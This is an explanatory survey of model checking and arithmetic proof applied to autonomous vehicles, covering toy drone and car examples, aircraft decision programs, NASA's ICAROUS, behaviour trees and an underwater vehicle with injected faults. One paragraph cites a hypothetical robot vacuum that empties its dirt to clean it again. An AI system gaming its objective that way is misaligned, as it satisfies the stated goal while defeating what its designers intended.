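# Model checking and arithmetic verification of autonomous vehicle behaviour: what has been shown and where it breaks down

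## How a vehicle's behaviour is checked by search and by arithmetic

Model checking and arithmetic verification are two families of methods for establishing, before an autonomous vehicle moves, what its software can and cannot do. Model checking automatically searches every state that a model of the software can reach to decide whether a stated property always holds. A property is a precise statement of what the vehicle must always, eventually or never do, such as "the car never touches the car in front" or "the aircraft eventually turns away from converging traffic". Arithmetic verification proves statements about numbers (distance, speed, delay, the output of a neural network) for every value in a range.

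Model checking and arithmetic verification are both formal methods, which treat programs and machines mathematically. Engineers use them because a test covers only one run. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, describes people testing until they run out of resources and patience. What would happen in the cases they did not try remains unknown. A search or a proof covers every run of a model, but not of the vehicle itself, and much of the difficulty comes from the differences between the two.

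"Arithmetic verification" is a descriptive label for several methods that specialists call by narrower names. It covers proofs over the real numbers, calculated bounds on what a neural network can output, and checks by a solver. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, and here it searches for values that break a rule. In all three methods the values form a continuous range, so no program could check them one by one.

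### Which layer each method checks

Most autonomous vehicles have layered software. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes the layers of Autoware, an open-source driving platform. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects and an estimate of the car's own position. Planning computes a path as a series of waypoints. Control converts the path into steering angles and accelerations. The vehicle, real or simulated, then carries these out and reports its new state. For most purposes, a coarser division into sensing, decision and control is enough.

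Model checking is usually applied to the decision layer. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, explain why a search is possible there. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies the plane, and the decision program intervenes only when the destination changes or something goes wrong. The program rarely uses exact sensor readings. A lower layer monitors them and raises an alert, which is either on or off, when a reading crosses a threshold. With a few dozen such alerts as input, the program has a finite number of situations to handle, while the aircraft's motion has infinitely many. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend mathematical analysis and simulation for the control layer, and tests in real surroundings for the hardware.

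Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop held two years earlier, likewise pair model checking with decision-making components and mathematical proof with low-level control. Neural networks do not fit this division neatly, because one network may recognise pedestrians and another may choose the acceleration. Arithmetic suits a network that chooses actions from a few numbers, such as the vehicle's speed and the gap ahead, but a network that reads camera images is much harder to check because nobody has defined exactly what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Some proofs do cover systems that use learned perception, however. Quanta Magazine credits Mitra's group with proving the safety of lane tracking for cars and of landing systems for aircraft.

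Researchers have worked mainly on the decision layer, or at least on the kinds of models that suit it. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. To describe the system, 117 papers used states and transitions and 12 used differential equations. Only 31 papers dealt with a learned component. These counts show what researchers attempted but don't measure how well it worked.

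### Searching every state: a drone with twelve states

A model checker works on a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, a relation giving the states that can follow each state, and a set of basic facts, each true or false in each state. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins at a starting state and follows the relation at every step.

Take a drone with three modes (cruise, avoid and land), a battery that is either ok or low, and an intruding aircraft that is either present or absent. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The drone starts in cruise, with the battery ok and no intruder. At each step its program looks at the battery and the sky and picks the next mode by a fixed order of priority:

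1. if the battery is low, land;
2. otherwise, if an intruder is present, avoid;
3. otherwise, cruise.

The battery can run low at any step and then stays low, and an intruder can arrive or leave at any step. Several transitions therefore lead out of each state, and the search follows them all.

Temporal logic is a notation for stating properties of runs over time. "Always φ" holds at a step if φ is true at that step and every later one. "Eventually φ" holds if φ is true at that step or a later one. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ comes true at that step or later and φ is true at every step before then. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens.

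A safety property is the easier kind to check. An example is "always, if the drone is landing, the battery is low". The search reaches ten of the twelve states from the starting state, along 28 transitions. The two states it never reaches are those in which the drone is landing with the battery ok, so the property holds.

The liveness property is "whenever an intruder is present, the drone eventually avoids it", or in the notation, always (intruder present → eventually avoid). It fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample, a run in which the property is false:

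| Step | Mode | Battery | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cruise | ok | absent |
| 1 | cruise | low | present |
| 2 | land | low | present |
| 3 and ever after | land | low | present |

The battery runs low in the same step that the intruder appears. Landing has priority, so the drone lands, and because the battery never recovers, the avoidance rule is never applied. This run is infinite, but the tool can find it in a finite search because an infinite run through finitely many states must revisit a state. To refute a claim that an event eventually happens, the tool only needs to find a path to a loop in which the event does not occur.

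Suppose the designer swaps the first two rules. Every state with an intruder then leads to avoid, and the property holds. But "whenever the battery is low, the drone eventually lands" now fails, because an intruder that never leaves keeps the drone avoiding for ever. The landing property does hold, with the same program, if the designer assumes that other aircraft leave the sky clear again and again.

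NASA's ICAROUS, a prototype for the on-board software of unmanned aircraft, has the same structure on a larger scale. Its decision module runs one handler at a time, and landing takes priority over following the flight plan, which takes priority over take-off. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz investigated why the flight-plan handler did not start by itself after take-off. They modelled three components in the model checker Spin, fixed the flight plan at six points and let the aircraft take between one and three steps to reach each. Spin found a loop in which every trigger stayed false permanently after take-off, because no line of the program set the mission status to "flight". After they fixed this, the handler sent the same flight plan repeatedly. After they fixed that too, Spin produced a counterexample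 in which the landing handler took over before the flight-plan handler had run its closing routine. The fourth version of the model had all the properties they wanted.

### Calculating over a range: a car on a line

The property that a drone "eventually" avoids an intruder sets no deadline. A drone that does so after a thousand steps satisfies it, and a step has no length in seconds. Whether a vehicle turns or brakes soon enough depends on distances and speeds, which are real numbers.

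Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the arithmetic with a deliberately simplified car. It moves along a line and is at position p, and it must keep p greater than 0. One can picture a wall at 0. The controller chooses the velocity v, which takes effect at once, and it chooses again after at most T seconds. Before accepting a velocity the controller applies one test:

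p + Tv > 0

This test keeps p positive at all times, which can be shown by induction. The car starts with p > 0. Suppose p > 0 when the controller makes a choice. After t seconds, where t lies between 0 and T, the car is at p + tv. If v is zero or positive, p + tv is at least p, which is positive. If v is negative, p + tv is at least p + Tv, which the test requires to be positive. So p > 0 throughout the interval and at the next choice, where the same reasoning applies. The controller also always has a choice available, since v = 0 always passes the test.

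For example, at p = 10 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, any velocity above −20 metres per second passes the check. If the controller picks −19, the car may be at p = 0.5 metres half a second later, and the next velocity must then be above −1. The car can keep approaching the wall forever without touching it.

The condition p > 0 is an invariant because it holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it always holds. Proving this by induction serves the same purpose as the search did for the drone. The induction covers infinitely many positions, velocities and moments of choice at once, for a trip of any length. It also covers every controller that respects the test, whether cautious or reckless.

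The car is an example of a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. The controller chooses v, and the car then moves according to p′ = v, where p′ is the rate of change of p. A clock ends each period of motion after at most T seconds so that the controller can choose again. Prebet and colleagues write this as a loop, (control; motion)\*, where the star means any number of repetitions. They state safety as a formula: if T > 0 and p > 0 at the start, then p > 0 after every possible run of the loop. KeYmaera X, a program for constructing such proofs and checking each step, verifies the formula using the invariant given above.

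A solver can also check the same car by looking for values of p, v and t such that p > 0, the velocity passes the test, t lies between 0 and T, and p + tv is 0 or less. None exist, and a solver that establishes this has proved the induction step. If a neural network chooses v from p, Prebet and colleagues show that one must verify that its output satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every p > 0. If a calculation shows that for positions between 10 and 11 metres the output cannot fall below −15 metres per second, then with T = 0.5 the sum p + Tv is at least 2.5, and that stretch of road is safe. Every other stretch needs the same check. Farrell and colleagues list several ways of doing the calculation, including logical solvers, constrained optimisation and methods that follow whole sets of values through the network.

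### What goes into a check and what comes out

Every check takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property. For the drone, these were the order of priority, the rules for battery and intruder, and the temporal formula. For the car, they were the test on v, the equation of motion with its limit T, and the condition p > 0. The environment model contains every assumption about the world outside the decision program, including sensors, physics and other traffic. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give the general form of the result in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements.

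The check can end in three ways: the property holds, the tool returns a counterexample, or the analysis does not finish. As Humphrey and Muñoz point out, a counterexample can result from a mistake in the design, the model or the property. For the toy drone, an engineer who wants to rule out needless landings might write "the drone is not landing until the battery is low". The model checker rejects this and returns a run in which the battery stays ok for ever and the drone never lands. The drone's behaviour is good, but the property is mistaken because "until" requires the battery to run low at some point. The property behind the intruder counterexample may also be mistaken, since a drone on the ground has nothing left to avoid. Perhaps it should have read "avoids it or lands".

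Checks often do not finish because the number of states grows exponentially as a model gains components or variables. A long property can also prevent a check from finishing. Humphrey and Muñoz verified that their aircraft reached point 4 of its plan before point 5, but when they wrote out the same property for all the points, Spin could not complete the search even with much more memory. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, describes a method that gives up completeness to handle larger systems, which means it may fail to confirm a property that is true. An unfinished or inconclusive check does not show whether the vehicle is safe.

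### What "holds" means for the physical vehicle

When a property holds, no run of the model breaks it. To extend this guarantee to the vehicle, one has to know that the vehicle and its surroundings behave as the model does. A correct proof can fail to cover the vehicle if one of its assumptions is even slightly wrong. In the example of the car on the line, the proof assumes that the controller responds within T = 0.5 seconds. If it takes 0.6 seconds, a car that starts at 10 metres with a velocity of −19 metres per second is already at −1.4 metres when the controller responds.

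Russell and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, a false assumption, from a wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. No proof can rule this out, because desirable behaviour has not itself been defined mathematically.

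Components that the model omits can also cause problems. After Humphrey and Muñoz had verified their repaired model, they made the same changes in an experimental version of the ICAROUS code and ran its 44 integration tests. The code passed 43 and failed one of the nine that involve the traffic monitor, which the model omitted. They had not found the cause when they reported the result, and the verified model could not show whether the omission was responsible.

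Fisher and colleagues respond to the problem by verifying only that a decision program never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. They make no claim about the effects of its actions. A rescue robot that leaves a collapsed building because its sensors missed a survivor still passes the check, because the choice was right given the information it had. The result is sound and useful, particularly to an investigator who wants to know whether the program or the sensors were at fault, but someone has to show separately that the sensors are good enough.

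Ishii measured how much of the real software's behaviour a theorem covers, using the part of Autoware that steers a car along its planned path. Ishii first used KeYmaera X to prove that, in a simplified model, the car stays inside a narrow corridor towards its next target point and has the right speed if it arrives, and that some permitted sequence of accelerations brings it there. Ishii then ran the actual software in two simulators on 163 driving tasks, set on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, and checked stretches of the recorded driving against the model's conditions. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, 83.9% of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one met every condition and reached the target. Every stretch that met all the conditions reached its target.

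The theorem gives no assurance for the other 16% and 23% of stretches, although a few of them reached the target anyway. The true gap is somewhat wider, because the percentages exclude 7 tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other that failed without leaving a log. All the stretches that met the conditions reached the target, but this is partly an empirical result, since the proof shows only that a successful sequence of accelerations exists, not that Autoware will choose it. All the driving took place in simulation.

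A proof can be useful even if it covers only some of a vehicle's driving. Farrell and colleagues note that most deployed autonomous systems work only within stated limits, such as a fenced site or a restricted set of tasks, and that these limits are often what makes deployment safe. A property that holds within such limits is valuable if the vehicle stays inside them or can detect when it has left.

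Evidence about how far these methods succeed on vehicles comes in several kinds, which answer different questions:

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive searches of decision programs | Can the program, as modelled, ever make a forbidden choice or fail to make a required one? |
| Proofs about motion | Which choices keep the vehicle safe for all speeds, distances and delays within stated limits? |
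| Calculated bounds on neural networks | Is there any input in a given range for which the network's output is dangerous? |
| Comparisons in simulation | How often does working software depart from what a proof allows? |
| Reports from industry and from physical robots | Do the methods find faults that matter in real products, and how much work do they take? |
| Limiting theorems | Which checks can no program complete, or complete in a reasonable time? |

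## Exhaustive searches of aircraft decision programs

The maker of a piloted aircraft must convince a regulator that the machine is safe, but can assume that a qualified crew will fly it. The maker of an autonomous aircraft must also show that the software makes decisions as a competent pilot would. Between 2011 and 2014, researchers at the University of Liverpool and Daresbury Laboratory investigated whether model checking could provide some of that evidence. Their standard was the UK's Rules of the Air, a legal text of about 15,000 words that pilots must follow.

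### Three rules in a small model

*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a control model written in Promela, the modelling language of Spin. Its four processes exchange messages. The Executive makes the decisions. A sensor unit reports approaching aircraft, a navigation manager reports when the heading needs correcting, and an air traffic control process grants or refuses permission to taxi. The sensor unit and the navigation manager send alerts at arbitrary moments, so the search covers every order in which alerts can arrive.

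The group chose three rules:

- when two aircraft approach head-on, each turns right;
- near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise;
- an aircraft does not taxi without permission.

An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome cannot obey both turning rules, which is partly why the group chose them. They resolved the conflict in the formula, which forbids a right turn near an aerodrome only when nothing is approaching. They also reduced ground signals, the local traffic pattern and a controller's instructions to a single true-or-false fact, "told otherwise". Spin confirmed each rule in milliseconds.

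### How a program of beliefs, goals and plans is searched

The group then rewrote the Executive as a rational agent, a decision program made up of explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They used Gwendolen, a programming language designed for agents that will be verified. A belief is just a stored fact, such as the current phase of flight, and a goal is just a stored aim. A plan has a triggering event, a guard (a condition on the beliefs and goals) and a list of deeds.

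Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012), print several plans from a version of the Executive. Put into English, one of them is:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | an alert arrives: an intruder is approaching head-on |
| Guard | the current flight phase is X |
| Deeds | delete the alert; record the flight phase as "emergency avoid"; store X for later; tell the flight control system to start avoiding |

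Another plan restores phase X when the alert ends. The matching property comes from the last and largest of the studies, which Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, published in 2014:

always (B intruder aircraft → eventually B flight phase is emergency avoid)

Here B means "the Executive believes that". Apart from B, the formula is in ordinary temporal logic. Similar letters stand for goals, intentions and actions.

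The group checked such properties with Agent Java PathFinder. It extends Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that searches the possible executions of a Java program. Gwendolen programs run on an interpreter written in Java, so the tool can execute the agent and test the property at each step. When more than one thing could happen next, such as the sensor reporting an intruder or not, the tool follows one branch, then backs up and follows the other. On a branch where the alert arrives, the plan above fires and changes the flight phase, which satisfies the property. A counterexample would be a run in which the alert arrives and no plan ever makes that change, perhaps because no guard is true.

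The great advantage of this method is that the tool checks the same code that the agent will run in operation, as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. With Promela, an engineer has to write a separate model and then argue that it matches the software. But checking one rule with this method took minutes or hours instead of milliseconds.

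The 2011 agent had 44 plans and satisfied the same three rules. To test the method, the group deliberately introduced a fault by removing the priority given to avoidance over navigation. The aircraft would start turning right to avoid an intruder, then turn left to correct its course. The model checker found the fault when it checked the head-on rule.

They also gave the agent some discretion. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn would then make a collision more likely. The group added plans that made the agent turn left in that case. This breaks the letter of the head-on rule, so they rewrote the property to account for the other aircraft's intention, and the agent passed. Pilots call this kind of judgement airmanship, and a human pilot would probably do the same. The model checker confirmed only that the program made the exception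 the designers had chosen, not that the exception was a good one.

### Twenty-three properties

By 2014 the Executive was flying a virtual aircraft, VEC123, through eleven phases, from waiting at the airport ramp to taxiing in at the destination. It communicated with seven subsystems: air traffic control, the detect-and-avoid sensor, environmental reports, fuel, navigation, the route planner and vehicle health. The Executive polls these subsystems, requesting updates from each in turn. Polling stops messages from overwhelming the program and also makes the state space smaller. If each subsystem had one message to deliver and the messages could arrive in any order, the search might have to follow 7! = 5,040 orders, compared with only one when the polling order is fixed.

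Eight of the 23 properties come from the Rules of the Air. The other fifteen are airmanship requirements, which the group drew up after interviewing experts. They include checking the fuel before taxiing, diverting when airspace closes, and no longer pursuing a mission once it is complete.

The number 23 makes the coverage sound broader than it is. Three of the rules about collisions share the formula printed above, and the rule about keeping 500 feet away appears twice in different forms. Seven of the airmanship properties require only that the Executive keeps polling a particular subsystem. For example, the requirement that a commander pay attention to air traffic control became "always, eventually the Executive has polled the air traffic control subsystem", which a program could satisfy while ignoring every reply.

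The head-on rule also became weaker, because the 2011 formula required a right turn and the 2014 formula requires only a switch to the emergency-avoid phase. The route planner chooses the turn, and the group assumed that the planner, the sensors and the flight controls all work correctly. These assumptions are reasonable for a study of decisions, but a faulty planner could steer the aircraft left into the intruder while all the checked properties of the Executive remained true.

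### A fuel reading that stayed in memory

Most of the properties held when the group first checked the 2014 program, but some failed. In the one failure that Webster and colleagues describe in full, the program violated the property that the Executive eventually deletes any belief it has about its fuel level. If an old reading remains alongside the next one, the program could use the wrong figure to approve a route that the aircraft lacks the fuel to fly.

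Agent Java PathFinder reported a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. To find the cause, the group ran the check again in a mode that prints every belief and goal at each step. In the failing state, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh airport and returned to the ramp, but a fuel reading of 200 litres was still in memory. The group first suspected the plans for approach and landing, because these are the last to request a fuel level, but those plans deleted their reading correctly. The group then went through the whole program and found that it receives a fuel level at three points: before taxiing out, before the approach and before taxiing in. The program deleted the second and third readings but not the one for taxiing out.

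The repair added one deed to one plan. The new search found no error and covered 365 states in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds. It ran much longer than the first search because it had to cover every reachable state, while the first could stop at the first violation. Each state took about 20 seconds because the tool was executing the Java interpreter underneath the agent as well as the agent itself, some 1.7 billion instructions in all. The second search ended less than a day after the first, in September 2012, so the repair was quick.

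Trials in a flight simulator had not revealed the fault, because the virtual aircraft always carried enough fuel for its mission. To expose it there, someone would have had to think of making the aircraft land with too little fuel. The exhaustive search did not require anyone to devise that scenario, but someone still had to specify the property to check.

### Sensor messages or distances in feet

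For nearly all of these properties, the environment model contains only messages. An intruder is represented by an alert that may or may not arrive, not by a position and a speed. If a sensor gives one bit of information, two branches cover everything the program could receive from it at that moment. The model is therefore very general, and it is easy to build because the modeller only needs to know what messages the subsystems send. But it contains no distances, so the 500-foot rule can only mean that if the sensor raises its 500-foot alert in flight, the Executive eventually starts to avoid the intruder.

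To check the distance itself, Webster and colleagues built a more explicit physical model in 2012. They recorded a manoeuvre in a flight simulator and reproduced it with headings, speeds and positions. One intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft at the same height and never changes course. The sensor detects the intruder at 20,000 feet, and the unmanned aircraft turns right and later turns back. The group cut the Executive down to the plans needed for this manoeuvre and checked that the separation never fell below 500 feet.

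With the sensor range fixed, the model has only one run, so the check is much like an ordinary test. The group then varied the range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, and the rule held in all 1,001 cases. The smallest separation was 944 feet at the shortest range and 1,129 feet at the longest.

This covers many values of one quantity in one kind of encounter. Adding ten intruder speeds and ten headings would raise the number of cases to 100,100, and values between the steps would still go unchecked. A proof over continuous motion, like those researchers later applied to the collision-warning system ACAS X, covers those values too. The physical model can also cover less of the program than the simple one. If no intruder in the model comes close, the search never enters the branch in which the program responds to one. Webster and colleagues recommend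 using several environment models at different levels of detail, which seems right because neither model replaces the other.

The flight simulator was most useful for correcting the model's physics. At a sensor range of 20,000 feet, it gave a smallest separation of 820 feet, 309 feet less than the model checker's environment model gave. The modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees per second. When the group added that turn rate, the model gave 929 feet, and the 500-foot rule still held for every sensor range. The group suspected that the remaining 109-foot difference came partly from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they did not model.

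Both errors were on the dangerous side, because the model kept the aircraft further apart than the simulator did. The group compared the two only at the longest range. If the original model also overestimated the separation by 309 feet at the shortest range, the correct figure there would be 635 feet instead of 944, and the margin over the rule would shrink from 444 feet to 135. A model checker would not have found these errors, since it takes the physics as given. The simulator is also a model, and it could not be compared with a real aircraft because VEC123 was a virtual prototype.

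### NASA's ICAROUS software

The Liverpool group wrote the program it checked, while Humphrey and Muñoz, working at NASA in 2024, started from existing software and a known fault in its flight-plan handler. The developers had worked around the fault by adding code that started the handler manually.

Their Spin model has three components. Cognition makes decisions, Guidance follows the flight plan, and Pycarous is a simulation framework that runs the other two at every time step. They left out the Traffic Monitor, which predicts conflicts with other aircraft, and the Trajectory Manager, which plans paths around forbidden zones. Waypoints in the model have numbers but no positions. They fixed the length of the flight plan because Spin needs a definite number. They argued that the program's logic does not change with the length, which is plausible for this fault, but the argument rests on their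 reading of the code, not on the search.

In the repaired design, the take-off handler sets the missing mission status as it finishes. The flight-plan handler sends its plan once, stays active until the landing handler takes over, and then runs its closing routine. Humphrey and Muñoz could then remove the developers' workaround from their experimental version of the code.

Humphrey and Muñoz do not report how many states Spin searched or how long the search took. Only the timing of the flight varies in their model, and six waypoints and a landing, at one to three steps each, allow at most 3⁷ = 2,187 timings. Spin still failed to finish when the property listed all the waypoints in order, because in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of temporal operators in the formula.

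Under Pycarous, the components run one after another in a single thread. On board an aircraft, ICAROUS runs on NASA's core Flight System, where the components run in separate threads and can interleave in many orders, some of which occasionally cause tests to fail. Humphrey and Muñoz left this harder problem for later work, although Spin was designed for problems of this kind.

### Searches from 2025 and 2026

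Recent tools handle much larger models. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) checks behaviour trees, which are decision programs built as trees of tests and actions. The vehicle works through the tree from the root at every time step. A simple translation for a model checker uses one transition for each node visited. BehaVerify compresses each time step into one transition, which reduced the time for one check on a 263-node test tree from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

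One of their examples is a drone whose tree has more than 30 nodes. It flies in a space of 61 by 61 positions with heights from 0 to 80. Another research group had published the design, and that group's tool could not confirm within five minutes that the drone stays inside its height limits. BehaVerify confirmed it in 87 seconds. As with the fuel reading, checking one more property revealed a fault. Serbinowska and colleagues found that the drone does not always land when its battery is critical, which the original designers had not checked. Some nodes in the tree resume whatever they were doing at the previous step, so a drone that is already responding to a low battery can skip the test for a critical one. The two tools treat such nodes differently, and the rebuilt tree is only the closest equivalent of the original, but Serbinowska and colleagues attribute the flaw to the tree's design.

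They also checked a drone that a small neural network steers across a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network takes four whole numbers as input, with only 10,000 possible combinations, so BehaVerify ran the network on all of them and gave the model checker the resulting table. Of two networks, one chose the right action for all its training examples and the other for 99.95% of them. Neither ever steered the drone into an obstacle, but the less accurate one could leave it stuck short of its destination forever. Checking single outputs would have missed this failure, which appears only when the search follows the drone over many steps. The table grows with the number of possible inputs, so the method cannot handle camera images.

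Other recent work searches a drone's motion rather than its decision program. *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems* divides a 33-by-33-metre area into one-metre squares.

In the drone example from *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)* (2025), wind and other disturbances can slightly alter the drone's speed and direction. The model has 1,089 states, and checking each of five temporal properties took between 1.3 and 3.4 seconds. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also assigns probabilities to the disturbances, with each probability known only to within a range. Its drone models have between 787 and 2,430 states but up to 14.9 million transitions, and the running time increases with the number of transitions.

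| Search | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Executive after the fuel repair (Webster and colleagues) | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| Behaviour-tree drone, height limits (Serbinowska and colleagues) | about 7.5 million | 87 s |
| The same drone with its tree rewritten | about 95,000 | 0.48 s |
| Drone on one-metre squares | 1,089 | 1.3 to 3.4 s |

The state counts are not directly comparable, because a state of the Executive contains the memory of a running Java program, while a state of the behaviour tree is a short list of numbers and flags. The model checker can process large sets of these shorter states at once. The newer tools are faster because they search a compact model, but someone again has to make sure that the model matches the flight code. BehaVerify reduces the risk of a mismatch by generating both from one description.

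### Whether regulators accept such evidence

None of these studies reports that a civil aviation authority has accepted a model-checking result as evidence about an autonomous aircraft's decisions. One obstacle, which Webster and colleagues acknowledge, is that Agent Java PathFinder would first have to pass a rigorous qualification, because a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the aircraft. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011, so their use is not in itself the obstacle.

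Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, tried to follow the DO-178C standard for a drone's collision-avoidance software. Using Alloy, a tool that looks for counterexamples among a small number of objects, they found that the written requirements allowed the drone to detect a threat and make no manoeuvre. They corrected the requirements before writing any code. Their Spin results are weaker evidence. Spin found no violations, but it never reached some parts of the model, and a property can hold merely because the search never reaches the situation it concerns. One formula, meant to guarantee a manoeuvre for each detected threat, does not mention threats. The team did not complete the integration phase.

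Military aviation has a separate approval process, but in 2020 it had no approved route for autonomous decisions either, according to Costello and Xu in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*. They studied how a large US Navy helicopter might choose its own landing site, and examined the specification with a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Four senior naval officers judged the resulting protocol adequate, provided its assumptions were valid. Expert opinion counts as evidence in the Navy's process, but these officers had helped write the requirements, and their agreement was not a flight clearance.

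A formal proof has helped to justify real flights at NASA's Langley Research Center. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors, small programs that check a drone's behaviour in flight and warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The safety case included a proof that the monitors' code was correct, along with randomised tests of their memory use, running time and resistance to crashes. This falls short of certifying an autonomous pilot, since the monitors only give warnings and the safety case concerned research flights.

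Outside aviation, staff of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation have co-written principles for autonomous robots in hazardous places. Luckcuck and colleagues report that, under these principles, autonomous components should be as transparent and verifiable as possible. This favours programs like the Executive but does not commit the regulator to accepting any particular check.

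## Exhaustive searches of underwater vehicles with faults added

A survey submarine may spend days where nobody can contact or retrieve it. Autosub6000, an uncrewed vehicle that surveys the seabed at depths of several thousand metres, can operate for up to 8.6 days and travel 1,000 kilometres. It has spent 24 hours under Arctic sea ice and travelled 30 kilometres beneath an Antarctic ice shelf, beyond the range of its mother ship and with no possibility of rescue if something broke. Its software therefore has to detect and respond to faults without help.

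The aircraft studies mostly assumed that sensors and flight controls work correctly. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues instead searched a model of Autosub6000 in which parts can fail.

### A submarine as 27 processes

The team started from a model in the standard engineering tools Simulink, which describes continuous motion, and Stateflow, which describes states and the transitions between them. A compiler turned the 15,000-line model file into 27 agents for MCMAS, a model checker for systems of many agents. An agent here is any process with its own state, which can be much simpler than the rational agents of the aircraft studies. Some agents represent mission control, the battery, the emergency abort system and the echosounder, which detects objects ahead. Another represents the sea, and another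 represents the person on the mother ship, who can have an acoustic beacon lowered into the water to guide the vehicle home.

Several agents share the work of avoiding obstacles. When the vehicle meets an obstacle, it turns 180 degrees, goes back along its path to a safe distance and tries a new track parallel to the first. One agent times this process and another counts the retreats.

### How the faults get into the model

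A search of this model alone would cover only a submarine in working order. Engineers can write faulty behaviour into a model by hand, but this takes a long time. Ezekiel and colleagues used a compiler that does it automatically, a technique called fault injection. Ezekiel and Lomuscio, in *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, describe the steps, using a computer-network protocol as their example:

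1. Start from a model in which every part works.
2. Choose a part and a rule for how it goes wrong. One rule makes a variable stick at a certain value once it reaches it. Another replaces a correct new value with a wrong one.
3. Add an extra agent for each fault, which acts as a switch. The part follows the faulty rule when the switch is on and behaves correctly when it is off.
4. Choose when the switch can be on: constantly, at random moments, after a random start, until a random stop, or before or after a particular action.
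5. Let each run begin either with the switch disabled for good or with the switch free to operate.
6. Search the enlarged model.

The enlarged model still contains every fault-free run because of step 5. Each of the thirteen switches is either disabled or free, giving 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so the search also covers runs in which several faults occur together.

Ezekiel and colleagues chose their 13 faults with the vehicle's engineers. The faults include a low battery, an avoidance process that goes on too long and too many retreats from an obstacle. Some are hazards rather than breakdowns, such as an object in the vehicle's path or too little clearance under the ice. The team then converted the enlarged model back into a Stateflow diagram to check whether they had defined the faults correctly.

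### Two properties about a low battery

The first property concerns what the vehicle does. Mission control has a state called the first termination exception, which is one of its ways of ending a mission early. In words, the property is:

always (no fault visible from the ship can occur in this run, and the low-power fault has occurred → eventually first termination exception)

The condition about visible faults probably excludes runs in which the person on the ship sees a problem and calls the vehicle home, which would end the mission differently. The property held when checked with MCMAS. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the result does not show that the vehicle will still have enough battery charge to surface.

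The second property concerns what mission control can work out about the fault. Ordinary temporal logic cannot express this, so MCMAS adds an operator, "agent i knows that φ". An agent's local state is the content of its memory. Agent i knows that φ if φ is true in every reachable state of the whole system in which agent i has the same local state as now. "Knows" means only that the agent's memory and the model together rule out every case in which φ is false, and does not imply awareness. Anything an agent knows in this sense is true in the model, whereas a belief in the aircraft studies could be wrong.

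A toy version with three reachable states illustrates the definition:

| State | What has happened | Local state of mission control |
|---|---|---|
| A | battery low | first termination exception |
| B | avoidance went on too long | first termination exception |
| C | nothing | mission running |

Suppose the system is in state A, where the battery is low. Mission control has the same local state in A and B, so what it knows depends only on these two states. It knows that "the battery is low or avoidance went on too long", which is true in both, but it does not know that "the battery is low", because that is false in B.

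The real property has five faults instead of two, namely low power and four ways in which obstacle avoidance can fail. Whenever mission control is in the first termination exception, it knows that at least one of the five faults has occurred, but it does not know of any particular fault that it has occurred. MCMAS also reported this property as true.

Whether this is enough depends on what the vehicle does next. Ezekiel and Lomuscio point out that in a computer network, it may be enough to know that some temporary fault has occurred, because the response is to resend the message, but routing around a broken workstation may require knowing exactly which fault it was. If the submarine's only response is to end the mission, it does not need to know which of the five faults has occurred. For it to abandon one blocked track and continue the survey when the battery is full, the designer would have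 to give mission control more information.

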